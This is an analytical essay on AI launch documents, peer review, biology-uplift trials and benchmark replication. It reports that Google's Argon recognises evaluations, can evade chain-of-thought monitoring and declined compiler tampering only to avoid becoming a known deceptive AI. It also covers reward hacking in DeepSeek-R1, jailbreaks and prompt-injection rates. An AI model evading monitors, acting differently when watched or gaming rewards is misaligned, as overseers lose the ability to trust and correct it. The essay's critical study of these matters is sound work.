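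The Argon card does only part of this. According to thezvi, the intended uses cover practically everything that benefits from more intelligence. The listed limitations are those common to leading models, such as hallucinations, plus occasional slowdowns and timeouts. The card gives March 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, with a warning that it may be earlier in some fields. A law firm would want to know how often the model invents a court case. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to answer such questions, but that was easier for a smile detector than for a model people can use for almost anything.

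Google's safety report adds that hallucination rates have fallen by more than two thirds, but without the starting rate, the law firm cannot tell whether its staff still need to check every citation.

Benchmarks of business tasks are closer to what a buyer needs, but they are often too broad. Argon came first on the Vals Index, with 68.9% against 67.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.1% for GPT-6 Astra. As Hindustan Times explained, the index weights results by each sector's share of the American economy. The law firm needs only the legal score, and a model that leads by two points overall could still come second or third in law. thezvi considered Argon a substantial advance for Google but still preferred to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

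If the firm wants the model to read incoming email, prompt injection may matter more than any of these scores. Carbon resisted every attack on the Gray Swan benchmark, while Argon failed 0.7% of the time. Whether that is an improvement depends on the number of attacks, which a card could report. A model that fails 0.7% of the time would have about a 12% chance of a perfect score on 300 independent attacks, but would be very unlikely to get one on 3,000.

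Carbon's early customers had less information. Google first offered the model to a group of cybersecurity experts at the end of October, but Google DeepMind's list of model cards, whose newest entry is dated 5 November, does not include Carbon.

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people as they tried out different model cards for language models, all much simpler documents than the ones discussed here. Some participants were experts in machine learning, language processing or AI ethics, and the others were analysts who used such models at work without formal training in them. Some of the cards were interactive, so readers could test the model on examples and see the results. The researchers concluded that interactive features could help guide the analysts if the designers chose the wording, visual cues and warnings carefully. Interviews with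 30 people can show what readers find difficult, but not how common each difficulty is. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since nobody could judge a model's biological risks by typing in a few examples. For the law firm, however, trying the model on the firm's own documents is probably still the best test available.

### Policymakers

Legislators and regulators have to decide whether a company is keeping its promises and whether the government should step in. The overall verdict is more useful to them than the scores, but they can understand it only if they also read the company's definitions.

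In the Argon report, Google says it "cannot rule out" that the "unmitigated" model, meaning the model without safeguards, is "approaching" three thresholds. This is weaker than saying that the model has reached them, and it does not describe the product with its safeguards on. The thresholds are for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, information that could help someone cause severe harm with biological weapons, and stealth and situational awareness, which might let a model undermine or evade human oversight.

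Google calls the first two Critical Capability Levels, but the third is only a Tracked Capability Level. This distinction comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a tracked level calls for a proportionate assessment and response when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. The new framework also requires better protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models that pose misuse risks. A policymaker who wants to know what Google's verdict obliges it to do therefore needs the framework and the safety report, and the 14-page card is mostly useful for learning that both exist.

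Even a specialist, thezvi, had trouble with the definitions. He called the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing" and had to offer his own interpretation of it.

The section on AI research is easier to use because Google put its conclusions in the headings. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and found that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. A policymaker can read both conclusions in the contents page, but would need to know how much acceleration Google counts as significant to compare the first with Anthropic's estimate that progress is 1.88 times as fast as before.

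Google reached these conclusions through what it calls a holistic assessment, in which staff consider many kinds of evidence together. thezvi thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its managers only want to look responsible. He has found the three major labs' practical decisions reasonable so far. A regulator cannot judge a company's culture from the company's own report, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as inspections or past conduct.

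METR (2025) wrote a sample safety framework for companies, based on the European Union's code of practice. It also separates the general framework from the report on each model, and it includes a section on when to update that report. An update can matter more to a policymaker than the original report, because the verdict on a model may change once it is in use. Google says its model cards may change, but its public list gives only one date for each card.

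### Safety researchers

Researchers get the most from the long report because they want to know how models behave and whether the company's methods can detect bad behaviour. Google devotes 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the threats it considered, the results of outside testing, and whether the model might have recognised the tests or deliberately done badly. Another eight pages cover safeguards against misuse, including how Google rates the severity of a jailbreak. In the model card, Google wrote only that its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which doesn't help readers who don't know the thresholds.

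thezvi found several results that a shorter document would probably have lost. Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and the evidence on whether this changes its behaviour points both ways. Google watches for misconduct partly by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Argon can often get round this monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. In one piece of reasoning, Argon decided against tampering with a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." A researcher would want to know whether the model would have refrained without an audience. No summary score could have raised that question.

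The reviewer thezvi found the report frustrating. He thought it often focused on the wrong details, and he could not tell what many of the scores meant. In *Gemini 3*, his review of the previous generation, he had similarly complained that Google withheld information or made it hard to understand.

The report's structure partly supports this criticism. Google describes threat models for each kind of misuse, which should help readers connect a score with a danger. But its general account of elicitation is only about a page long, the cybersecurity chapter adds about another page, and the weapons chapter has no elicitation section of its own. Low scores are ambiguous without this information, so two pages seem very little for a report of this size.

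thezvi also accused Google of choosing comparison models selectively. He wrote that the report compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins. He considered *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, the clearest case.

In the report's summary, Google compares Argon with different models on different measures, using 3.1 Pro for avoiding forbidden content and 3.8 Flash for prompt injection. Google's list of model cards dates 3.1 Pro to February 2026 and 3.8 Flash to September, so the comparison with 3.1 Pro covers almost eight months of progress and the one with 3.8 Flash about six weeks.

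The change may have an innocent explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's previous large model and 3.8 Flash was its most recent model, so either is a sensible comparison. Google may also have lacked results for one of them on some tests. But a reader who sees only the favorable comparison cannot tell whether Google chose it for one of these reasons or reported selectively. Google could remove the suspicion by giving both models' scores on every test, or by stating which scores it lacked.

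### Evaluators who want to rerun a test

An evaluator has to decide whether a result is worth repeating. A model card can supply little of the information needed for a rerun beyond the name of the test and the score. The long report is a better starting point, but repeating the tests Google ran without guardrails would also require a version of the model that ordinary customers do not get.

Readers sometimes need to know the version of a test as well as its name. In October, Hindustan Times reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.7% on GraphWalks, a test of how well a model handles very long inputs. Two weeks later, it reported 71.8% for the same model on a test of the same name. The two figures most likely come from versions of the test with inputs of different lengths. An evaluator who picked the wrong version might accuse a company of exaggerating its score by 27 points.

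Evaluators can also help other readers, if companies identify them. A commenter on thezvi's Gemini 3 review asked why Google did not name the outside organisations that had tested the model. The commenter argued that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer. Naming the testers would give journalists someone to call, with almost no downside for Google.

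### Who benefits from a long report?

The case for long reports is strongest for safety researchers, because they have no way to recover details that a company leaves out and can skip any they don't need. thezvi approved of Google's combination of a compact card and a very long report, despite his complaints about the contents. A short report would have given him fewer meaningless scores, but it might also have omitted Argon's reasoning about the compiler.

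Other readers rely on someone else to decide what to skip. thezvi thought his Argon review was probably for "diehards" and members of technical staff. He took three posts to cover the Opus 4.7 card, and 4o4-ai then published a summary of the first. People who read that summary got Anthropic's findings third-hand, after thezvi and then the site had chosen what to include.

Even very diligent readers skip material. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, an earlier post by thezvi, covers a 145-page paper on Google's approach to safety. He praised the paper and its 10-page summary but warned that he would pass over many interesting parts. If a handful of bloggers are the only outsiders who read a launch document closely, a finding that does not interest them may reach nobody. They also have no duty to cover the next model.

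Most readers need a short document that includes the bad news. Cutting the long report would not help the public, who do not read it, and would leave specialists with less information. The Argon card includes some bad news, since Google acknowledges there that it cannot rule out several danger thresholds. But for the red-team results, the card reports that the model passed without explaining what passing required. Anthropic's summaries have a similar weakness when they leave out a result that got worse.

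A good summary also has to rank the risks, because readers cannot judge how important a risk is from the number of pages it gets. Google gives harmful manipulation 15 pages and cybersecurity seven, but of the two, it names only cybersecurity in its summary as possibly approaching a critical level.

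## What does a research paper add, and what does peer review check?

Google has compared its technical reports to academic papers, and many launch documents have a paper's abstract, charts and references. A document can have all of these and still leave out the method. Even when a paper describes its method in full, outside experts may not have assessed it.

### The form of a paper

A research paper usually has a question, a method, results, a discussion of limits, and citations. Readers who know the question can tell whether the researchers answered it or switched to one with a more favorable answer. If the paper describes its method, other specialists can look for mistakes and, with enough access, repeat the work. Citations lead to earlier studies that may have found faults in the same test. A system card is about a product, so a developer can report dozens of tests without stating a question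 that might have had an unfavorable answer.

None of this requires peer review. Company researchers often post preprints that have not gone to a referee, an expert who assesses manuscripts for a journal or conference.

OpenAI's 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known example of a document that has the form of a research paper but omits the method. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data to predict text and then trained further on human feedback. That description would have fitted many models of the time. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety.

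*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper from the same month, complains that almost all the necessary details were missing and estimates the size of the training data from what OpenAI did publish. The estimate was about 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 20 times the largest dataset any developer had reported, and there was no obvious source for that much text. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had found one or the estimate was wrong.

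Most of the missing details concern how OpenAI built GPT-4, and outsiders can judge many safety tests without them. The training data are an exception, because nobody can independently check for contamination without knowing what they contained. OpenAI planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, which might have helped those advisers but not readers of the report.

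### DeepSeek-R1 before and after review

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a preprint that described the method. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues explain how they trained the model to work through a problem before it answers. For the first version, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether each final answer was right. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives the learning rate, the number of training steps, the maximum answer length and other settings of the kind OpenAI had withheld.

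Research papers also report what went wrong. For example, adding worked examples to a prompt consistently made R1 perform worse. When another model assigned the rewards, longer training could teach R1 to collect them without doing the task properly.

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story, describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety.

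DeepSeek revised the preprint too. In the revised version, Guo and colleagues write that R1's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added AI-generated text. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

This mattered because the press had reported in January that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's models to train R1. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models.

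Readers know of this answer because the paper was published with documents from its review. *Nature* had offered authors this option since 2020. Slashdot's *Nature Journal Mandates Public Peer Review For All New Research Papers* reports that in June 2025 the journal began publishing referees' reports and authors' responses automatically for new submissions. Referees stay anonymous unless they choose otherwise. System cards rarely include anything similar, so their readers do not learn which objections the company heard or how it answered them.

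However, the documents contain DeepSeek's denial but no proof of it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure. He was reassured mainly by other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1, which suggested that DeepSeek's method could work without OpenAI's output. The best evidence therefore came from outside the review, from laboratories that could attempt replication because DeepSeek had published its method.

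In a safety statement also included in the revised preprint, Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbreak can make R1 produce plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. They add that further training could remove the protections from a publicly available model. They tested the model on public and in-house benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks, and rated its inherent safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They rated its safety as superior when DeepSeek's "risk control system" was added.

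The comparison with GPT-4o is reassuring only if GPT-4o was safe enough, and GPT-4o answered half of the dangerous chemistry requests in the tests by Bowen and colleagues. The higher rating depends on a system separate from the model. Anyone who downloaded the weights and ran them without such a system had only the moderate protection, and could remove even that with further training. The referees got a clearer account of R1's safety, but approving the paper did not mean judging the model safe to release. By the time the paper appeared, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face.

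### The case for reviewing language models, and a critic's reply

In *Nature*'s coverage, Tunstall supported reviewing language models and called the paper a welcome precedent. He said it is very hard to evaluate whether AI systems pose risks unless developers share much of their process publicly. Sun thought rigorous review helps verify a model's validity and usefulness, and that other companies should follow DeepSeek.

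A journal gives referees leverage to get their questions answered, because authors who ignore a question risk rejection. A company can share its process without a journal, as DeepSeek did in January, and can publish a system card even if it ignores questions about it.

An AI governance researcher thought the referees had been too lenient. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* looks back on the researcher's critique, which appeared in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The critique's strongest point concerns training data. According to the critic, the main text of the *Nature* paper has only one sentence on the data, which says they all came from the internet. The 83 pages of supplementary material list how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but do not explain exactly where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected them, or whether they raised problems of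 bias or copyright.

The revised preprint gives a little more detail. Guo and colleagues write that the prompts for one part of the training came from open datasets or from users who had agreed to share them. But "web pages and e-books" describes the training text of most language models, so readers still cannot tell which books or websites DeepSeek used, even though referees had asked about the data.

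The critic calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all the tests were static, while real attackers adapt. The objection is fair, though it also applies to many results in launch documents. The critic also complains that the paper doesn't discuss who is responsible if R1 produces harmful content. That seems to be a question more for legislators and courts than for referees of a paper on training methods.

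### What referees do not check

Referees normally work from the manuscript and whatever the authors supply with it. They consider whether the method could answer the question, whether the conclusions go further than the results, and whether the authors have overlooked earlier work. They do not normally rerun the tests, so they have to trust that the authors ran them as described and copied the numbers correctly.

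Referees do not ordinarily rerun a paper's experiments, partly because of the cost. DeepSeek spent the equivalent of $294,000 on training R1, on top of about $6 million for the base model, and no journal could ask a referee to repeat that. Rerunning only the safety tests would be much cheaper, but a referee would still need the test materials and the right version of the model. Some outsiders rerun tests, and some researchers have proposed conference rules on safety claims, but neither is part of ordinary review.

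The quality of review also varies considerably. Referees disagree with each other and can favour well-known institutions, and attempts to improve reviews with training and checklists have mostly been disappointing. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder argues that language models can now judge the soundness of machine-learning papers better than the average review does, and that they are better at catching errors in proofs, mistakes in code and departures from standard practice. This is his opinion, and he wants proper evaluations of how well such reviewing works.

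If he is right, automated referees could find many errors within hours, which would remove some of the delay. But they would have the same manuscript as a human referee. They might notice that an average does not match the scores in a table, but unless the authors supplied records that showed it, they could not discover that a tool had broken during the test, making the model look less capable.

### A randomised trial with novices

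One of the most careful studies of AI and biological risk is a preprint, and its rigour comes from its design. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

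The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus, and measuring the amount of a particular RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus formed the core of the study because together they resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless or low-risk, and the virus cannot cause disease. Participants received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

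The models ran without safety classifiers and included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 series, so the trial covered the same generation of models as the three reports that Reed and colleagues compared. Hong and colleagues measured whether people with access to the models could do the work, whereas those reports described how well the models answered questions.

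A trial's *primary endpoint* is the outcome that the researchers name in advance as the main answer to their question. In this trial, it was completing all three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far from statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

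Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task without a model, the estimate implies that 28% would succeed with one, but the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 52%.

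Other results also suggested a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the language-model group than of the internet group reached the step. In the cell culture task, 69% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant.

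A referee might question how strong the evidence for this last result is. The researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill. If the models had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

Someone could play down the danger by quoting the 5.2% and 6.6%, or stress it by quoting the 1.42. Readers can tell which was the planned result because the researchers registered the trial publicly before the participants started. They registered the detailed statistical plan later, but before they knew who had been in which group.

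They also disclosed their changes. After the trial, for example, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success from 100 billion to 20 billion genome copies per millilitre, because they had given participants so little DNA. They did this before they could know which group it would help, which eases the suspicion that such a late change could raise. The analysis code is also public, so other statisticians can check it for mistakes.

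The study had some ties to the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from several AI companies helped design and run the trial. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or running.

### How a system card reports the same kind of risk

Anthropic included a much smaller trial in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted the critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

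| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic's protocol trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 28 biologists: 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | A written protocol |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | 16 hours |
| Main measure | Share of people who completed three core tasks | Average number of critical failures, out of 18 |
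| Result | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Standard for judging it | Endpoint in a public register before the trial | Fewer than 1.8 failures would count as notable |
| Publication | 180 days after the last session | 42 days after Anthropic first used the model internally |

Anthropic found that the biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. But the groups were small enough that chance and circumstances could affect the results. In an earlier trial, people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful, but Anthropic points out that the earlier group also had four days instead of three. With ten people in each group, a few weak protocols could also account for much of the difference.

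The card covers far more than the laboratory trial does. More than a dozen experts tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help. Their median rating of the model was 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The model scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 22% for human experts.

The laboratory trial makes that last comparison hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the same test, yet the models did not clearly help novices finish the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Two in five participants with access to the models never uploaded an image to them. Novices may also miss errors in the models' answers that an expert would spot.

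Anthropic acknowledges in the card that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing it and carrying it out, and it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skills. Its conclusion on known weapons also needs weaker evidence than a claim of safety would. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether the model crosses the threshold, and applied strong safeguards anyway. A trial with 28 people is a reasonable basis for that precaution, though it would be a poor basis for removing the safeguards.

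### Rigour against speed

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial's last session. By then the models had successors, including Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card the paper cites. Six days after publication, Anthropic's staff began to use an early version of Mythos Preview. Peer review would have added to the delay. If it took eight months, the time between DeepSeek's preprint and the *Nature* paper, the reviewed version would appear more than a year after the trial ended.

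How much this matters depends on the finding. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents, a weakness that may not last. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was outscoring at least three quarters of human specialists on a test of designing RNA sequences. The test differs from the laboratory task, but the result suggests that a trial with the newer model might go differently. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

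The finding that a model can score well on tests yet give people little practical help should last longer. It concerns how test scores relate to practical help, which every developer that relies on written tests has to make assumptions about. But this too could change if people become better at using the models or if the models come with tools for guiding laboratory work.

A company deciding on a release next month cannot wait for an eight-week trial and six months of analysis. It has to use quick tests, and slow trials can later show whether those tests were a sensible guide. This works only if the company keeps some tests unchanged for long enough to compare them with the trial results. The Mythos Preview card omits several biology tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. This is understandable, but it leaves fewer scores to compare with any trial of older models.

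### How each channel corrects its errors

A clear advantage of launch documents is that errors can be corrected quickly. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026 and listed corrections at the front the next day. It had fixed two misspelt model names, renamed one of its measures to avoid confusion with a public leaderboard, and removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that came from Claude Opus 4.6.

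The remaining correction was more substantial. Anthropic had not used the latest version of the findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that had assessed the model's possible welfare. The list includes the sections that changed but not the old or new wording, so a reader would need a copy from the first day to see what Anthropic had got wrong.

Developers find some faults only when they evaluate later models. In the same card, Anthropic said it had dropped a set of computational biology tasks because of new concerns about how it had specified and scored them. It also said that these and the other omitted tests had played only a very limited role in its earlier assessments. Someone who looks up an older model's score on those tasks will not learn of the concerns unless Anthropic has also updated the older card.

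Preprint sites usually keep every version, so a reader can compare the first with the latest, but authors don't have to fix mistakes. For example, in the revised preprint on R1, Guo and colleagues write that they "did the data contamination in pre-training", but they must mean that they removed the contamination.

Journals correct papers more formally and more slowly. They publish a notice that states the error, or retract the paper if its conclusions no longer hold. They may resist small changes even before publication. The critic of the R1 paper found at the proof stage that "data sheets", a standard form of documentation, had become "data tables". The journal allowed only corrections of errors that directly compromised the science, and the critic had to persuade the editor that this one did.

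Papers also attract published criticism, while criticism of launch documents mostly appears on blogs. A critique in another journal is a permanent, citable account of a paper's weaknesses. But it doesn't change the paper, and someone who reads only the *Nature* article may never see it.

### What companies and researchers stand to gain

A company publishes a launch document when it most wants attention for its product. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" and as its best-aligned model so far by essentially every measure it had. The card's "impressions" section includes outputs that staff found especially striking or amusing. Anthropic also wrote that it was alarmed by the industry's direction, which is unusual in promotional material, although warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capabilities.

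Legal risk, by contrast, gives a company reason to qualify its claims and choose its definitions carefully, because it may later have to answer for a promise of safety. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that, on a very literal reading of its threshold for new biological weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help". It said that this was not the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. This may well be an honest clarification, but a company that wanted to avoid crossing its own threshold would do the same, and readers have only Anthropic's explanation to judge by.

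Researchers want to publish, and journals tend to prefer results that are new or surprising. A team that finds no effect may never write up the study, and a company can publish its favourable studies and withhold the rest. Public registration helps because it leaves a record that a trial took place. Hong and colleagues could not easily have hidden their disappointing main result or replaced it with the more interesting figure of 1.42.

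Journals' preference for novelty also limits which safety results get peer reviewed. *Nature* published the R1 paper because of its new training method, and the safety tests were published as part of the paper. A routine biology test of the tenth model in a series would interest very few journals, even if millions of people were about to use the model.

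## Can outsiders repeat the tests?

Companies that keep their models closed rarely make replication as easy as DeepSeek did with R1. The version they tested may not be available to buy, or safeguards may change its answers. The questions or the test harness may be private, the run may cost too much, and the company may have changed the model since. Outsiders who wanted to test Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 faced most of these obstacles at once.

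### Versions that are not on sale

In Anthropic's June card, many of the results on hacking, behaviour and new biological weapons describe Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, rather than the safeguarded Fable 5.

Some of the biology results came from a version that Anthropic did not offer even to those partners. Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, for its red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known weapons. It did not directly compare this version's performance with that of the finished Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. That is probably right, though a partner with access only to Mythos 5 could not confirm it. No company should sell such a version to the public just so outsiders can check its scores, so these results need another kind of check.

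For ordinary work, Fable 5 is often a good substitute for Mythos 5. Both models scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer's desktop, according to a table from R&D World (2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 scored lower because the classifiers sometimes switched a task to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through.

Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own. If it had taken over a random share of Fable 5's tasks, that share would have to be about 70% to explain the drop from 88.0% to 84.3%. More likely, the classifiers were triggered on tasks where Mythos 5 had a large lead, or switching models itself lowered the score. Either way, an outsider who measured 84.3% could not calculate Anthropic's 88.0% from that result.

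### Refusals and substituted answers

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when the classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5, the result depended on how the tester reached the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered instead. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Testers who used the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, got a refusal and could choose to have Opus 4.8 retry the request.

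Testers disagreed about how to score this. The companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI benchmark AI models, Agents' Last Exam is a test of long tasks, and the ARC Prize Foundation tests abstract reasoning.

| Tester | Extent of refusals or substitutions | Treatment | Score for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% of tasks in its index | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 64.9, in first place |
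| Vals AI | Nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions | Scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8's answers and once with refusals as failures | 75.14% with Opus 4.8's answers, 74.92% without |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | Separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% alone, 22.0% overall |
| ARC Prize | Not applicable | Declined to run its verified tests | None |

Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score from Vals AI, but it made the science score much lower. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the model fell from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th place. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 account for the whole difference, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37% of the questions.

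The higher figure is partly Opus 4.8's score, and the lower one counts questions that never reached Fable 5 as wrong answers, so neither measures what Fable 5 knows about science. Customers with the fallback switched on can use the higher figure as a guide to the product. Estimating how much a successful jailbreak would reveal requires the score with the classifiers off, which outsiders could not measure.

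The results from Agents' Last Exam are more informative. On the tasks Fable 5 did alone, it scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (23.8%) and well above Opus 4.8 (15.8%). On tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. These numbers are slightly inconsistent. If the switch had affected 35% of equally weighted tasks, the overall score would have been about 21.0%, not 22.0%. Readers would need the result of each task to find out why.

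*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. A score without classifiers describes a model the public can't use, and a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. The paper's conclusion is slightly overstated, because the tasks Fable 5 did alone do measure its abilities directly, though they leave out the subjects that matter most for severe risk.

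### Private questions

Anyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep the prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over questions that it keeps private to guard against contamination. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without sharing those questions. In September, Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published result on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test.

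Private tests also limit what readers can check in independent rankings. In the September version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%, partly to stop developers from gaming the ranking. Outsiders can't fully rerun those tests, so they have to trust Artificial Analysis for those results much as they would have to trust a developer, though Artificial Analysis has no model of its own in the ranking.

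### What a different harness can do to a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness plain so that models from different companies play under the same conditions.

OpenAI was puzzled when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average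 human tester had scored 48%.

A developer has an interest in a harness that raises its score, but OpenAI named the settings, so others could try them. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness that retains reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

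| Reasoning effort | Score with standard harness | Score with Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the standard harness. The Provider Adapter run also cost less at every setting. The 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement is genuine, and an outside organisation measured it. But according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports mistakenly compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had done the same in its own launch coverage. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large.

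ARC Prize argues that its standard harness is the fair way to compare companies and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI recommends testing a model with the settings its customers get. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with clear labels. For dangerous capabilities, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker can pick whichever harness works best. Sol's score tripled without any change to the model, so a low score on a plain harness is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

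Most disagreements are smaller. OpenAI reported 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives 85.77% using the Terminus 2 harness. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the results differ by fewer than three tasks, which supports OpenAI's number reasonably well.

Developers' figures for their rivals need more caution. In the chart from R&D World, OpenAI's figures for three Claude models are all lower than the ones Anthropic reported:

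| Model | OpenAI's figure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 82.7% |

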